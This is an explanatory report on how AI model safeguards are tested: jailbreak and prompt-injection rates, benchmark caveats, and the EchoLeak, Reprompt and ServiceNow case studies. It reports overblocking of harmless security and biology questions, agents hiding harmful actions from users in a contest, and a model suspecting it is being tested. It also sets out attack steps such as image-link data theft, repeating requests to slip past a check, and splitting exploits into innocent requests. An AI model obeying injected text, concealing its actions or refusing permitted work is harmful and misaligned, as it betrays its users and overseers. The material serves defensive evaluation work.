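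Much of Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 against tree-search attacks came from empty replies. It returned nothing to 44% of the tree-search and persuasion attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. When the models did answer, tree search succeeded about equally often against both, at 9.7% and 10.1%. Franco interprets the empty replies as the model declining to engage, but some may have been classifier blocks, which leave API requests unanswered by default.

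In a product with a fallback, those blocked requests would go to another model. Opus 4.8 was the weakest of the three at resisting requests for hacking help. Attacks succeeded on 26.7% of its tests on phishing and ransomware and 21.9% of those on developing exploits, while both Fable models were at or near zero. The fallback could therefore send a jailbreak attempt to a model that is more likely to comply, though also less capable of causing serious damage. A vendor should test the fallback model as well as the main one.

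Fable 5.1 did worse on psychological manipulation and white-collar crime, where attacks succeeded in 45.6% and 31.7% of tests, respectively. Anthropic's hacking classifiers don't cover fraud or scams unless malware or another hacking element is involved, although separate classifiers cover some of the excluded topics. A manufacturer worried about forged invoices therefore can't rely on strong results against hacking.

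The study did not include a finished product's system prompt, output filters or monitoring, which would probably lower the rates. But the judges saw only the answers that the first model had flagged, so they couldn't catch any harmful answers it missed.

### Experts against the full safeguards

Anthropic's current classifiers build on its 2025 research on constitutional classifiers, which learn from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. Its plan that year combined classifiers that block content in real time with more powerful ones that look for jailbreaks afterwards. The plan exempted some users from the blocks. To build its later classifiers for hacking, Anthropic collected harmful exchanges, altered them to resemble jailbreaks, and repeatedly added new attacks from automated red-teamers. It gave extra weight to long agent tasks, which it considers the main route to widespread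 abuse.

Anthropic hired outside firms to attack Fable 5.1 with these safeguards on. Trajectory Labs sent more than 6,500 requests over about 74 hours, trying to produce exploits for publicly documented flaws, but never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan ran an automated attacker on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions and got useful answers to two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones.

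Trajectory Labs got furthest by splitting the work into innocent-looking requests and never telling Fable 5.1 the target or the overall aim. The testers made some progress this way in ten sessions. In four of those they got an exploit, but only after a weaker second model had supplied the critical steps. Better classifiers won't easily stop this, because each request is harmless by itself. Monitoring a whole account can help, but if the second model belongs to another company, neither developer sees the complete attack.

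Earlier in 2026, experts at the UK's AISI broke the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works across a class of harmful requests. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking query OpenAI supplied, including in agent tasks with several steps. The experts developed it in six hours, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

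AISI's testers may have had help with GPT-5.5 that criminals lack. When they examined OpenAI's biology safeguards in 2025, OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes and its internal policy guidance, and switched off individual layers of safeguards so that the testers could attack the others separately. If they had similar access to GPT-5.5, they would have needed less time than an outsider.

Expert hours are still a useful measure because they show how much effort safeguards add for an attacker. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found a 40-fold difference in the effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's work, reported a similar increase for some models, from 10 minutes to 7 hours. The time also varied by subject, with about 5 hours needed to get help with biological misuse and 10 minutes for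 other harmful content. AISI nevertheless found weaknesses in every system it tested. Davies reported that models' general capability predicted less than 10% of the variation in their resistance to jailbreaks, so buyers can't rely on a more capable model to have better safeguards.

Automation could make these hours a less reliable guide. In February 2026, AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

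The damage from a jailbreak depends on what it lets an attacker do. Anthropic has drafted a scale that rates jailbreaks from 0 to 4 by how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks they work on, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easily others can find them. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 regardless of the other factors. For example, a jailbreak that got a model to find the Log4Shell flaw would have been serious in December 2021, before any tool could detect it, but would score 0 today because every scanner can now detect the flaw.

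Anthropic applied the same reasoning to the Amazon researchers' jailbreak, which led to Fable 5's suspension in June. It found that less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws. Anthropic had an interest in calling the jailbreak minor, but anyone with access to those models can repeat the comparison. A buyer can ask for a similar one whenever a vendor dismisses a reported jailbreak.

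### Harmless requests that get blocked

Most people who ask about security or biology have legitimate reasons, so a cautious classifier mostly inconveniences legitimate users. When Fable 5 came out, Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM's X-Force, complained that it rejected even requests to read a blog post if the subject was remotely related to hacking. SC Media also reports that Matt Suiche, another security specialist, found that asking for "secure code" triggered the safeguards.

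A pseudonymous tester, seconds0, tested Fable 5 on 120 harmless multiple-choice questions from a public collection of exams. The classifier blocked 43 of them (36%), including all 15 on high-school biology, but none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The test was small and deliberately included sensitive subjects, so 36% is not a general block rate. A buyer can easily repeat the test with questions from its own field.

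A vendor's reported refusal rate may leave out requests blocked by classifiers. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless requests on sensitive topics and that Fable 5.1 refused none. Both figures come from API tests without the production classifiers, so they count the model's own refusals but not the classifier blocks that caused the complaints.

The classifiers have since become less intrusive. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5, though more than Opus 5. In Anthropic's early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Blocks fell by about 60% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

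A buyer can't tell from the 55% figure how often its own staff will be blocked. If Fable 5.1 blocked 20 of a security team's 1,000 requests, a 60% fall would leave 8 blocks, and if it blocked 200, the same fall would leave 80. The figure also combines mistaken blocks with correct ones, so it alone can't show that the classifiers became more accurate. It comes from claude.ai, Claude Code and Cowork, so the change may differ for a vendor's product that calls the API.

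A mistaken block does less harm if a fallback model answers the request instead. With Fable 5.2, Opus 4.8 answers blocked cybersecurity requests and the newer Opus 5 answers blocked biology requests. A fallback may answer an engineer's simple questions well but hard ones much less well, so a buyer should test it on difficult work.

Monitoring can also interrupt work unrelated to hacking. OpenAI warned that its extra checks on GPT-6 Astra might slow or stop legitimate tasks, especially when an agent runs for a long time. If the monitor for unauthorised model actions pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task run through the API stops. A purchasing assistant that works overnight through the API could therefore leave a comparison half finished.

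Some monitoring requires the developer to keep customers' data. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic normally retains data for 30 days for safety monitoring of its newest models. Eligible customers can avoid this retention, and the company is testing a form of monitoring that checks prompts and answers inside the customer's own systems. A manufacturer that has promised its suppliers confidentiality needs to know which arrangement its vendor uses.

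### When the buyer hosts an open-weight model

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Hosting one gives the manufacturer control over its data and updates, and the developer can't suspend the service. But the developer's classifiers, fallback, account monitoring and vetting normally run on the developer's servers and don't come with the download, so the manufacturer or its vendor has to build replacements.

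Refusal training comes with the model, but anyone who can modify the parameters can remove it. Both attacking models in Franco's study were versions of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models with their refusal training removed. Davies reported that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. A vendor that further trains a downloaded model on purchasing work may accidentally weaken its refusals, so the buyer needs test results for the adapted version.

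Developers can try to make protection more durable by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026, AISI reported that this reduced dangerous abilities in open-weight protein models, which biologists use to study and design proteins, without much harm to the models' other abilities. The protection may not survive further training, because someone who has the missing material can train the model on it.

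Users can remove the safeguards on open-weight models, and this matters more as those models improve. AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Strong safeguards on closed models therefore delay attackers by months, and a business should expect attackers to have capable, unrestricted models whichever model it buys.

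A self-hosting buyer can add a safeguard classifier and keep logs to guard against misuse by its own staff or customers, but it can't assume that a published defence will suit its model. Mia and colleagues tested representative defences against nine jailbreak attacks on two small open-weight models. Protection varied greatly with the model and the attack, and the defences sometimes made the models refuse many more harmless requests or answer much more slowly. Many defences call a model again for every check, so an agent that takes thirty steps to compare three offers may need thirty extra model calls.

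## Competitions and developers' published attack rates

A public competition attracts hundreds of people with different habits and ideas, compared with the few dozen experts a developer can hire to attack its model, and pays the ones who succeed. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) describes an early competition that ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and asked researchers to develop indirect prompt injections against specific defences.

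A much larger contest followed in 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, by Zou, Lin and colleagues, reports that participants spent a month trying to make agents built on 22 models break their own rules. More than 60,000 of their 1.8 million attacks succeeded, or about 3%. The team then used the data to build a benchmark, on which attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time against every agent tested. The two rates differ mainly because the 3% includes every failed experiment, while a benchmark can start from attacks that already work. Both rates are accurate, and a buyer could see either one in a sales presentation.

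### A competition on hidden injections

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week contest that the testing firm Gray Swan ran in late 2025 with $40,000 in prizes. AISI and several large developers helped design its 41 scenarios. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded.

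Each scenario paused an agent partway through an ordinary task, just before it read something an outsider could have written, and the participant wrote that text. In one scenario, a user asked the agent to check urgent emails, and the participant controlled a marketing email in the inbox. The participant's goal was to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The harmful action was always close to what the agent was already doing, which made it harder to spot than a sudden bank transfer would be.

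In most scenarios, the agent also had to conceal what it had done. Code checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. A language model then scored the agent's final answer from 0 to 10 on questions such as whether it gave the attack away, and the attack had to score above 7 on each. Dziemian and colleagues added the concealment requirement because most users read only the final answer. The full record of an agent's actions is usually available but too long for people to check routinely.

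The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because of the concealment rule, both figures understate how often the models did something harmful. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in about 53% of those cases. Opus 4.5 hid only about 24% of its harmful actions, so it must have taken harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. For example, if the purchasing assistant emailed competing prices to a stranger and then mentioned this in its summary, the contest would usually have counted the attack as a failure.

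The success rate also depends on the denominator. Participants could try an attack, look at the result and submit it for judging only if it seemed promising. They submitted about 68,000 of their 272,000 attempts. Successes were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions.

Attack success rates also varied widely by type of task: 4.8% against agents that used tools such as email, 3.1% against agents that operated a screen and 2.5% against coding agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate on screen tasks was 16.2%, nearly double its rate with tools. Opus 4.5 was also most vulnerable on screen tasks, where 1.1% of attacks succeeded.

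For every model, the number of successful attacks rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. By the end, they had broken Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

### Why a real attacker would have a harder time

Contest participants could read the whole conversation up to the point of attack, see which tools the agent had used and know which action they had to trigger. A dishonest supplier who emails an offer would rarely know what the clerk asked for, what else is in the archive or what the email tool is called. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to a single injected text, and warn against reading the rates as the frequency of real attacks.

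But the contest allowed the participant only one piece of text and the agent only one turn, so nobody could follow up. A real supplier can read the assistant's reply and send a second email that builds on it. Gray Swan also switched off extended reasoning for most of the models, to be fair to those without it, though many products leave it on. Reasoning may help a little against attacks. When the team later ran a collection of successful attacks on two versions of Kimi K2, 30% worked on the version that reasons first and 35% on the version that doesn't.

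### Attacks that carry over to other models

After the contest, Dziemian and colleagues collected 2,679 successful attacks and ran them on all 13 models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the collected attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. CAISI, which helped analyse the data, reports the same pattern.

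An attacker can therefore develop attacks on the most robust model available and expect them to work on weaker ones. This puts a buyer at risk if the vendor uses a cheap or obscure model, because the attacker doesn't need to know which model it is.

Some attacks needed little adapting. One participant contributed 63 nearly identical texts that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The texts presented the task as a simulation with its own control panel, so that the agent would treat the attacker's text as a privileged command. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that the weakness comes from how models in general learn to follow instructions, and that businesses need limits outside the model as well as better training.

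More capable models were only slightly more robust. The team compared each model's attack rate with its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and found a correlation of −0.31. With so few models, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about 30% of the time. Even if the correlation is real, capability accounts for only about 10% of the variation in attack rates, which is close to what Davies reported for jailbreaks. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science test, but their attack rates were 8.5% and 4.8%. The developer's training methods probably matter more than capability.

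### Bug bounties on finished products

The contest tested models in simulated settings, but a finished product has its own harness and safeguards, which can make a large difference. When Nguyen and colleagues moved successful attacks from a research harness into two commercial coding agents, only 22% worked again.

A bug bounty pays people for finding flaws in a real product, so it tests something closer to what a buyer would deploy. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a three-week public bounty on indirect injections against production harnesses. Gray Swan runs the bounty, and Reflection sponsors it with other leading developers. Reflection, whose open-weight model Beam is taking part, calls it the largest and most realistic test of its kind. The report came out while the bounty was still running and contains no results from it.

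Funding for this kind of testing is growing. In October 2026, Gray Swan announced what appears to be a separate $300,000 challenge with leading AI developers to find new red-teamers. It described the prize pool as its largest yet.

Even a good result in a bounty applies only to the product that people attacked. A vendor that puts the same model in its own harness can't use that result as evidence that its own product is secure.

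### What a headline rate contains

Gray Swan turns attacks from its competitions into a benchmark, and Anthropic publishes the results in its system cards. The version in the September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan chose because they worked on several models. The attacker's goals include stealing private data, destroying files and making payments.

Anthropic reports that attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt, 0.7% within 10 and 1.0% within 15. The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts. Most of the others had rates between 24% and 53%.

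Fable 5.1's results are impressive, but the 1.0% is an average over three kinds of work. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 4.1% of the time when the model operated a screen, 0.3% when it wrote code and 0.0% when it used other tools. A purchasing assistant that reads offers through a document tool is in the safest group. If the vendor has it click through suppliers' websites instead, the relevant rate is 4.1%.

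Gray Swan tested the Claude models with Anthropic's ordinary safeguard classifiers on but without its special protections against prompt injection. It tested other developers' models through their public services, which may include extra protections. Any resulting bias would probably favour the other developers, so it can't explain Claude's lead.

The attacks might also have favoured some models over others. A model that was a target in a competition tends to do worse on the resulting benchmark, because people wrote some of the attacks specifically for it. Anthropic therefore reports results only for models that weren't targets in the competitions behind the benchmark. This makes the comparison fairer, but the attacks were all developed against other models, so an attacker who practises on Fable 5.1 itself may do better.

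### How Opus 5 went from 2.0% to 4.8%

Anthropic had published results from an earlier version of the benchmark in July 2026, when it released Opus 5. Schneier (2026) quotes the main figures in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. Attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8. The best model from another developer, Muse Spark, had a rate of 16.5%, compared with 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 20.8% for the older GPT-5.5.

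By September, Opus 5's rate was 4.8%. Fable 5's had also risen, from 2.8% to 6.5%. Two things had changed in the test:

- By dropping some older models from the comparison, Anthropic could use more of Gray Swan's data, which added nine scenarios and 670 attacks.
- Gray Swan now had to leave Anthropic's blocking classifiers on, and these sometimes passed a request to an older model, which then faced the attack instead.

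The new scenarios and attacks probably explain most of the rise. Anthropic reports that for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the fallback model did no worse than the main model on this benchmark, but it gives no such breakdown for Opus 5.

On the same test, the attack rate fell by almost four-fifths, from 4.8% for Opus 5 to 1.0% for Fable 5.1. Comparing Fable 5.1's 1.0% with the July figure for Opus 5 would suggest that the rate had only halved. A vendor that upgraded its model in September could also have seen the published rate rise even though the new model was better. Comparisons using the Gray Swan results in the December tracker need the same care.

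Buyers shouldn't assume the 1.0% rate applies to Fable 5.2, released in November 2026. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2's classifiers block far fewer requests than Fable 5.1's, so fewer requests should go to an older model. The September rates describe a particular mixture of models, and the mixture will be different with Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 also expressed more often than earlier Claude models a suspicion that it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

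### From one attempt to fifteen

If every attempt has the same, independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

The published figures show how well this formula converts a one-attempt rate into a rate for any number of attempts. Because these figures are rounded, a rate of 0.4% could be anything from 0.35% to 0.45%, and the last column gives the resulting range.

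| Model and test | Reported, 1 attempt | Reported, 15 attempts | Formula, 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, July | 0.5% | 5.5% | 6.5–7.9% |
| Opus 5, July | 0.2% | 2.0% | 2.2–3.7% |
| Opus 5, September | 0.4% | 4.8% | 5.1–6.5% |
| Fable 5, September | 0.6% | 6.5% | 7.9–9.3% |
| Fable 5.1, September | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.7–2.2% |

In the first four rows, the reported rate is lower than the formula predicts, even allowing for rounding. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic's breakdown shows that attacks succeeded in five of 7,124 runs, for which the formula gives 1.0%, the same as the reported rate. However, five successes are too few to show whether attempts were independent.

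The gap between the formula's predictions and the measured rates grows with the number of attempts. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a Gray Swan test in November 2025 found that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. The formula predicts about 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred.

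The main reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Imagine that half of a company's tasks are immune and the other half fail 10% of the time. The average failure rate for one attempt is 5%, so the formula predicts 54% for 15 attempts. But the immune half never fails, and the vulnerable half fails 79% of the time within 15 attempts, so the average is about 40%. It can't rise above 50%, however many attempts the attacker makes.

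For fixed attacks, if attempts on each scenario are independent but the scenarios differ in difficulty, the true average is always below what the formula gives for the average one-attempt rate. The formula is therefore a cautious estimate of the average, but it can be badly wrong for a particular task. In the example, a buyer whose task is in the vulnerable half faces a 79% risk, not the 54% that the formula predicts.

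Real attackers can also do better than the formula predicts, because they learn which attacks work. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models those attacks had beaten, at least half worked again. An attacker might fail two hundred times with different texts, find one that works, and then have at least an even chance of success each time they reuse it. A one-attempt rate doesn't measure the success rate of such reuse.

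The expected number of successes is the success rate multiplied by the number of attempts, even if the attempts aren't independent. If a dishonest supplier sends the same doctored offer to 10,000 companies, and their assistants obey it 0.1% of the time on average, the expected number of companies hit is ten. Anthropic makes the same point about email, noting that the attacker doesn't have to choose a victim because one message can go to every inbox.

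### An attacker that practises

Gray Swan's benchmark is a static test. Reflection ran another, in which it planted one fixed message posing as the user in two sets of simulated tasks. Three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, carried out the attacker's goal at most 0.2% of the time. When Kurakin and colleagues attacked the same three models with cooperating AI agents, the attacks succeeded against each model in 99% of scenarios. The tasks and goals differed, but a gap that large must come mostly from the difference in attackers. Reflection warns that its results apply only to the one fixed attack it used.

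Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, is a harder test, combining search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human red-teamers. For Anthropic's coding test, Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it against the newest models on the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each scenario. In September 2026, Anthropic also published results from a stronger version trained for longer and on more varied attacks.

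The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios out of 40 in which at least one attempt succeeded. All the models could reason before answering. The "probes" are an Anthropic safeguard that inspects what a tool returns and flags anything that looks like an injected instruction.

| Model | Older attacker, no probes | Older attacker, probes | Stronger attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, probes |
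|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.3% (31) | 2.1% (18) | 56.9% (38) | 12.8% (36) |
| Fable 5 | 9.7% (31) | 2.4% (20) | 86.9% (40) | 34.1% (39) |
| Opus 5 | 2.7% (27) | 0.4% (11) | 90.9% (40) | 18.2% (40) |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7) | 0.1% (5) | 19.5% (36) | 15.8% (35) |

The stronger attacker changed the ranking as well as the rates. Opus 5 looked more than three times as robust as Fable 5.1 against the older version of the attacker, but much less robust than Fable 5.1 against the newer one. With probes on, changing only the attacker raised Opus 5's attack success rate from 0.4% to 18.2%.

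The figures in brackets matter more for a business facing attackers who will keep trying. With probes on, the stronger attacker failed in 87% of its attempts on Fable 5.1 but still broke 36 of the 40 scenarios. A vendor could truthfully report this result as either 87% of attacks blocked or 90% of scenarios broken.

Sonnet 5, a smaller model, did best in most of these tests, partly because it answered every request itself. Anthropic's classifiers sent most of the requests meant for Fable 5.1 to Opus 4.8, about 95% in the older test and 64% in the stronger one. Every successful attack in the stronger test came through Opus 4.8, and if the 64% figure is right, attacks succeeded in nearly nine out of ten of the requests it handled. None succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

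So the "Fable 5.1" row is largely a test of an older model, and it doesn't show that Fable 5.1 is immune. Gray Swan trained the attacker on earlier Claude models, not on Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 also received only the requests that the classifiers rated least suspicious, which may have been easier to resist.

Anthropic thinks the stronger test makes attacks far easier than they would be in real life, because the attacker practises on the exact scenarios it will face. A criminal normally can't see a company's system prompt or documents, and 200 failed attempts might attract attention. But a criminal could buy the same product to practise on, and could easily guess standard tasks such as reading an invoice.

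Which kind of work looks most vulnerable also depends on the test. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Fable 5.1 resisted nearly every attack on coding tasks and was weakest when operating a screen. Against Shade, it was weakest at coding, and only two of 2,800 attempts on screen tasks succeeded. The benchmark reuses attacks that people wrote against other models, while Shade's results depend on how well its training went for each kind of task. A low success rate for one attacker is therefore weak evidence that a whole category of work is safe.

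### With and without the product's safeguards

Anthropic publishes many of its rates both with and without added protection, which can work well in one setting and add nothing in another. In the coding tests above, the probes cut the success rate against Fable 5.1 by more than three-quarters with either attacker. On screen tasks, they made no difference to Fable 5.1, whose rate stayed at 0.07%, or to Opus 5 with reasoning on. For Sonnet 5 with reasoning off, the rate in the older coding test was slightly higher with probes (0.20%) than without them (0.15%), but the difference is probably noise.

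The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in July, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios with auto mode on. Auto mode combines the probes with a classifier that can block the agent's actions, so an attack has to get past both. Without them, the attack success rate was 3.7% for Opus 5 and 0.93% for Sonnet 5.

Anthropic repeated the test in September with 110 scenarios and ten attempts at each. With auto mode on, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 had no failures, and Fable 5 had one. With the safeguards off, 2.6% of the attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded, across ten scenarios. Most of these again came through a fallback model.

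These are good results for the combined protections, but nobody adapted the attacks to beat auto mode. Professional red-teamers developed them against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then reused them on newer models. The stronger Shade attacker shows how much adaptation can matter. It broke nearly every coding scenario with the probes on, though Anthropic didn't report the same test with the full auto mode. Zero failures in 129 scenarios is also consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2% in similar scenarios.

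A buyer needs to know which of the two columns describes its product. Claude Cowork always runs the probes, so the rate with safeguards applies to its users. A vendor that builds a purchasing assistant on the same model uses its own harness and presumably lacks auto mode's protections unless it builds something similar. For that vendor, the rate without safeguards is the safer starting point.

Small settings can matter as much as named safeguards. Against the stronger attacker, Sonnet 5's rate was 19.5% with reasoning on and 40.3% with it off. Gray Swan also found that some earlier results Anthropic had published as "without thinking" came from runs in which the model could reason, because a default setting had changed. Anthropic disclosed the error and corrected the figures. Anyone who had used the original figures to decide whether to turn reasoning off, for example to save money, would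 have been misled.

### Who runs the tests and who publishes the results

Every developer wants its model to look safe. Anthropic chooses which tests to publish, and Claude models rank well ahead of the others in its cards. In Google DeepMind's study with cooperating attackers, the most robust model was Google's own. Both findings may be correct, but buyers should be cautious about accepting a ranking from a company whose own models are in it.

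Some of Anthropic's figures are more credible because they are unflattering. It voluntarily published a 90.9% attack success rate against a current model and disclosed that an older fallback accounted for most of Fable 5.1's failures. It also plans to use the stronger Shade attacker as its main coding test, which will make its future figures look worse.

Outside testing helps, but Gray Swan has a commercial stake in the results. It describes Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users of its platform, and it sells its own protection against injections, so it profits from both developers' business and buyers' worries. Several features of its late-2025 competition limit the effect of these interests. Participants saw the models under random false names, so they couldn't single out a company. AISI and CAISI, which don't sell models, received the full data. The results also reflected badly on some of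 the sponsors.

Developers also receive the attacks that succeeded against their own models, so they can fix the weaknesses. This helps users, but it may make a later benchmark easier for those developers if its attacks resemble the ones they already have.

Buyers can't easily check the published rates. Gray Swan released the software for the late-2025 scenarios but kept most of the attack texts private because criminals could use them. It published only 95 attacks, which had worked on Qwen but not on any closed model. Buyers can run their own attacks in the same scenarios or ask Gray Swan for a test on the full set of attacks.

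Safeguards can also hinder independent testers. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 after its release because they couldn't readily tell whether Fable 5 or a weaker model had answered. A tester in that position can't say which model an attack has broken.

Other developers publish much less. VentureBeat noted that Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 gives separate success rates for prompt injection in different kinds of work, which other developers don't do. In coding, for example, an adaptive attacker succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts, and safeguards cut this to 2.09%. Without such a breakdown, a buyer can't tell whether a system with a good average is weak in the setting the buyer needs.

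Rates for repeated attempts are often missing as well. Earlier in 2026, VentureBeat reported that the testing firm Promptfoo had raised the jailbreak rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 4.3% to 78.5% by continuing its attacks over several messages. It also reported that OpenAI's system card had no comparable measurement. OpenAI had used more than 400 outside testers, but that number doesn't measure how often their attacks succeeded.

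As a result, the public learned the July attack rates for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 from the system card of a competitor, Anthropic. Gray Swan ran the tests, which makes the numbers more trustworthy than if Anthropic had run them, but Anthropic chose which numbers to publish. A developer that publishes nothing may still have a robust model, but it leaves its customers to learn the attack rate from a competitor.

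## Attacks on products in use

Unlike entrants in a red-teaming competition, criminals don't have permission to attack and don't want credit, so most of what the public knows about attacks on working products comes from security researchers. A researcher typically finds a flaw, tells the vendor and publishes an account once the vendor has fixed it. This shows that a real product could fail, but not that a criminal ever used the flaw. Four of the five cases below are demonstrations of this kind. The fifth, an attack on the coding agent Cline, reached people who had installed the product.

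### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal this material by sending a single email. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how the attack worked:

1. The attacker sends an employee an ordinary-looking email. Its instructions read as if they were meant for the employee, so Microsoft's injection detector lets them through.
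2. The employee later asks Copilot about something confidential, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents.
3. Copilot obeys the email and adds an image to its answer. The image's web address contains the confidential data.
4. The employee's software loads the image automatically, which sends the address, and the data in it, to the attacker.

Microsoft had protections against the last two steps. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but it missed links written in another format. The chat window loaded images only from approved domains, but one of these hosted a Microsoft Teams service that fetched pages from anywhere. The data could therefore leave through the vendor's own service, as with Claude Cowork's approved connection to Anthropic's API.

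Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping outsiders' emails separate from internal documents, which would have stopped the attack at the second step, though Copilot would then sometimes miss a relevant email. The attack would also have failed at the fourth step if the chat window never loaded images from addresses the model had written, even if the model had followed the attacker's instructions.

Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before it became public, and customers didn't have to do anything. The company reported no known exploitation. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its type, but the term applies only to the product, since nobody has identified a victim.

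Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5 (high), according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Both scores measure how bad an attack could be, not how likely one was, so they are not enough to judge how worried a buyer should have been.

### Reprompt in consumer Copilot

Many AI products let a web address contain a question, which the product submits as soon as the page opens. In *Reprompt* (2026), the security firm Varonis describes using this feature to attack the consumer version of Copilot. The attacker writes the question and sends the victim a link containing it, which the victim only has to click once. The link leads to Microsoft's real website, so a user who checks the address will find nothing wrong.

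The attack doesn't fit neatly into the usual categories. An outsider wrote the text, as in an indirect injection, but it arrived through the user's input box. A system that trusts all user input would have trusted this text too.

Copilot could draw on the user's name, location and past conversations. It sent this data to the attacker's server inside the web addresses it requested. Varonis found that Copilot checked only the first request for sensitive data, so the attacker could get past the check by telling Copilot to do everything twice. The server then answered each request with a new instruction, and the exchange continued after the user had closed the chat. Because these later instructions came from the server, inspecting the original link wouldn't have revealed what the attacker would eventually ask for.

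Varonis reported the flaw in August 2025, and Microsoft had patched it by 13 January 2026 (Windows Central, 2026). The flaw did not affect the business version, Microsoft 365 Copilot. Varonis names no victims.

The attack would have failed if Copilot had shown the pre-filled question and waited for the user to send it. Applying the data check to every request would have blocked this particular leak. A buyer can test another product for the same mistake by repeating a blocked request several times in one session.

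### ServiceNow's cooperating agents

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to manage internal requests, such as reports of broken laptops. Its Now Assist agents can pass work to one another. In 2025 Aaron Costello, then head of security research at AppOmni, showed how an employee with few privileges could exploit these handoffs.

Costello set up a ServiceNow account that could file tickets but couldn't read other people's, and put instructions in a ticket's description. When an administrator asked an agent to categorise the ticket, the agent read the instructions. It couldn't carry them out alone, so it called on a second agent that could read and edit records. The second agent copied a confidential ticket into Costello's ticket, which Costello's account could read. The agents had the administrator's privileges because they act on behalf of whoever starts the task. In other tests,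 the agents gave a user administrator rights and emailed records out of the company. ServiceNow's prompt injection protection was on throughout.

ServiceNow told Costello that the agents had behaved as intended, and it clarified its documentation. Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that the behaviour "isn't a bug in the AI" but the result of default settings. These settings put agents deployed in the same place on one team and let them find each other, often without the customer realising.

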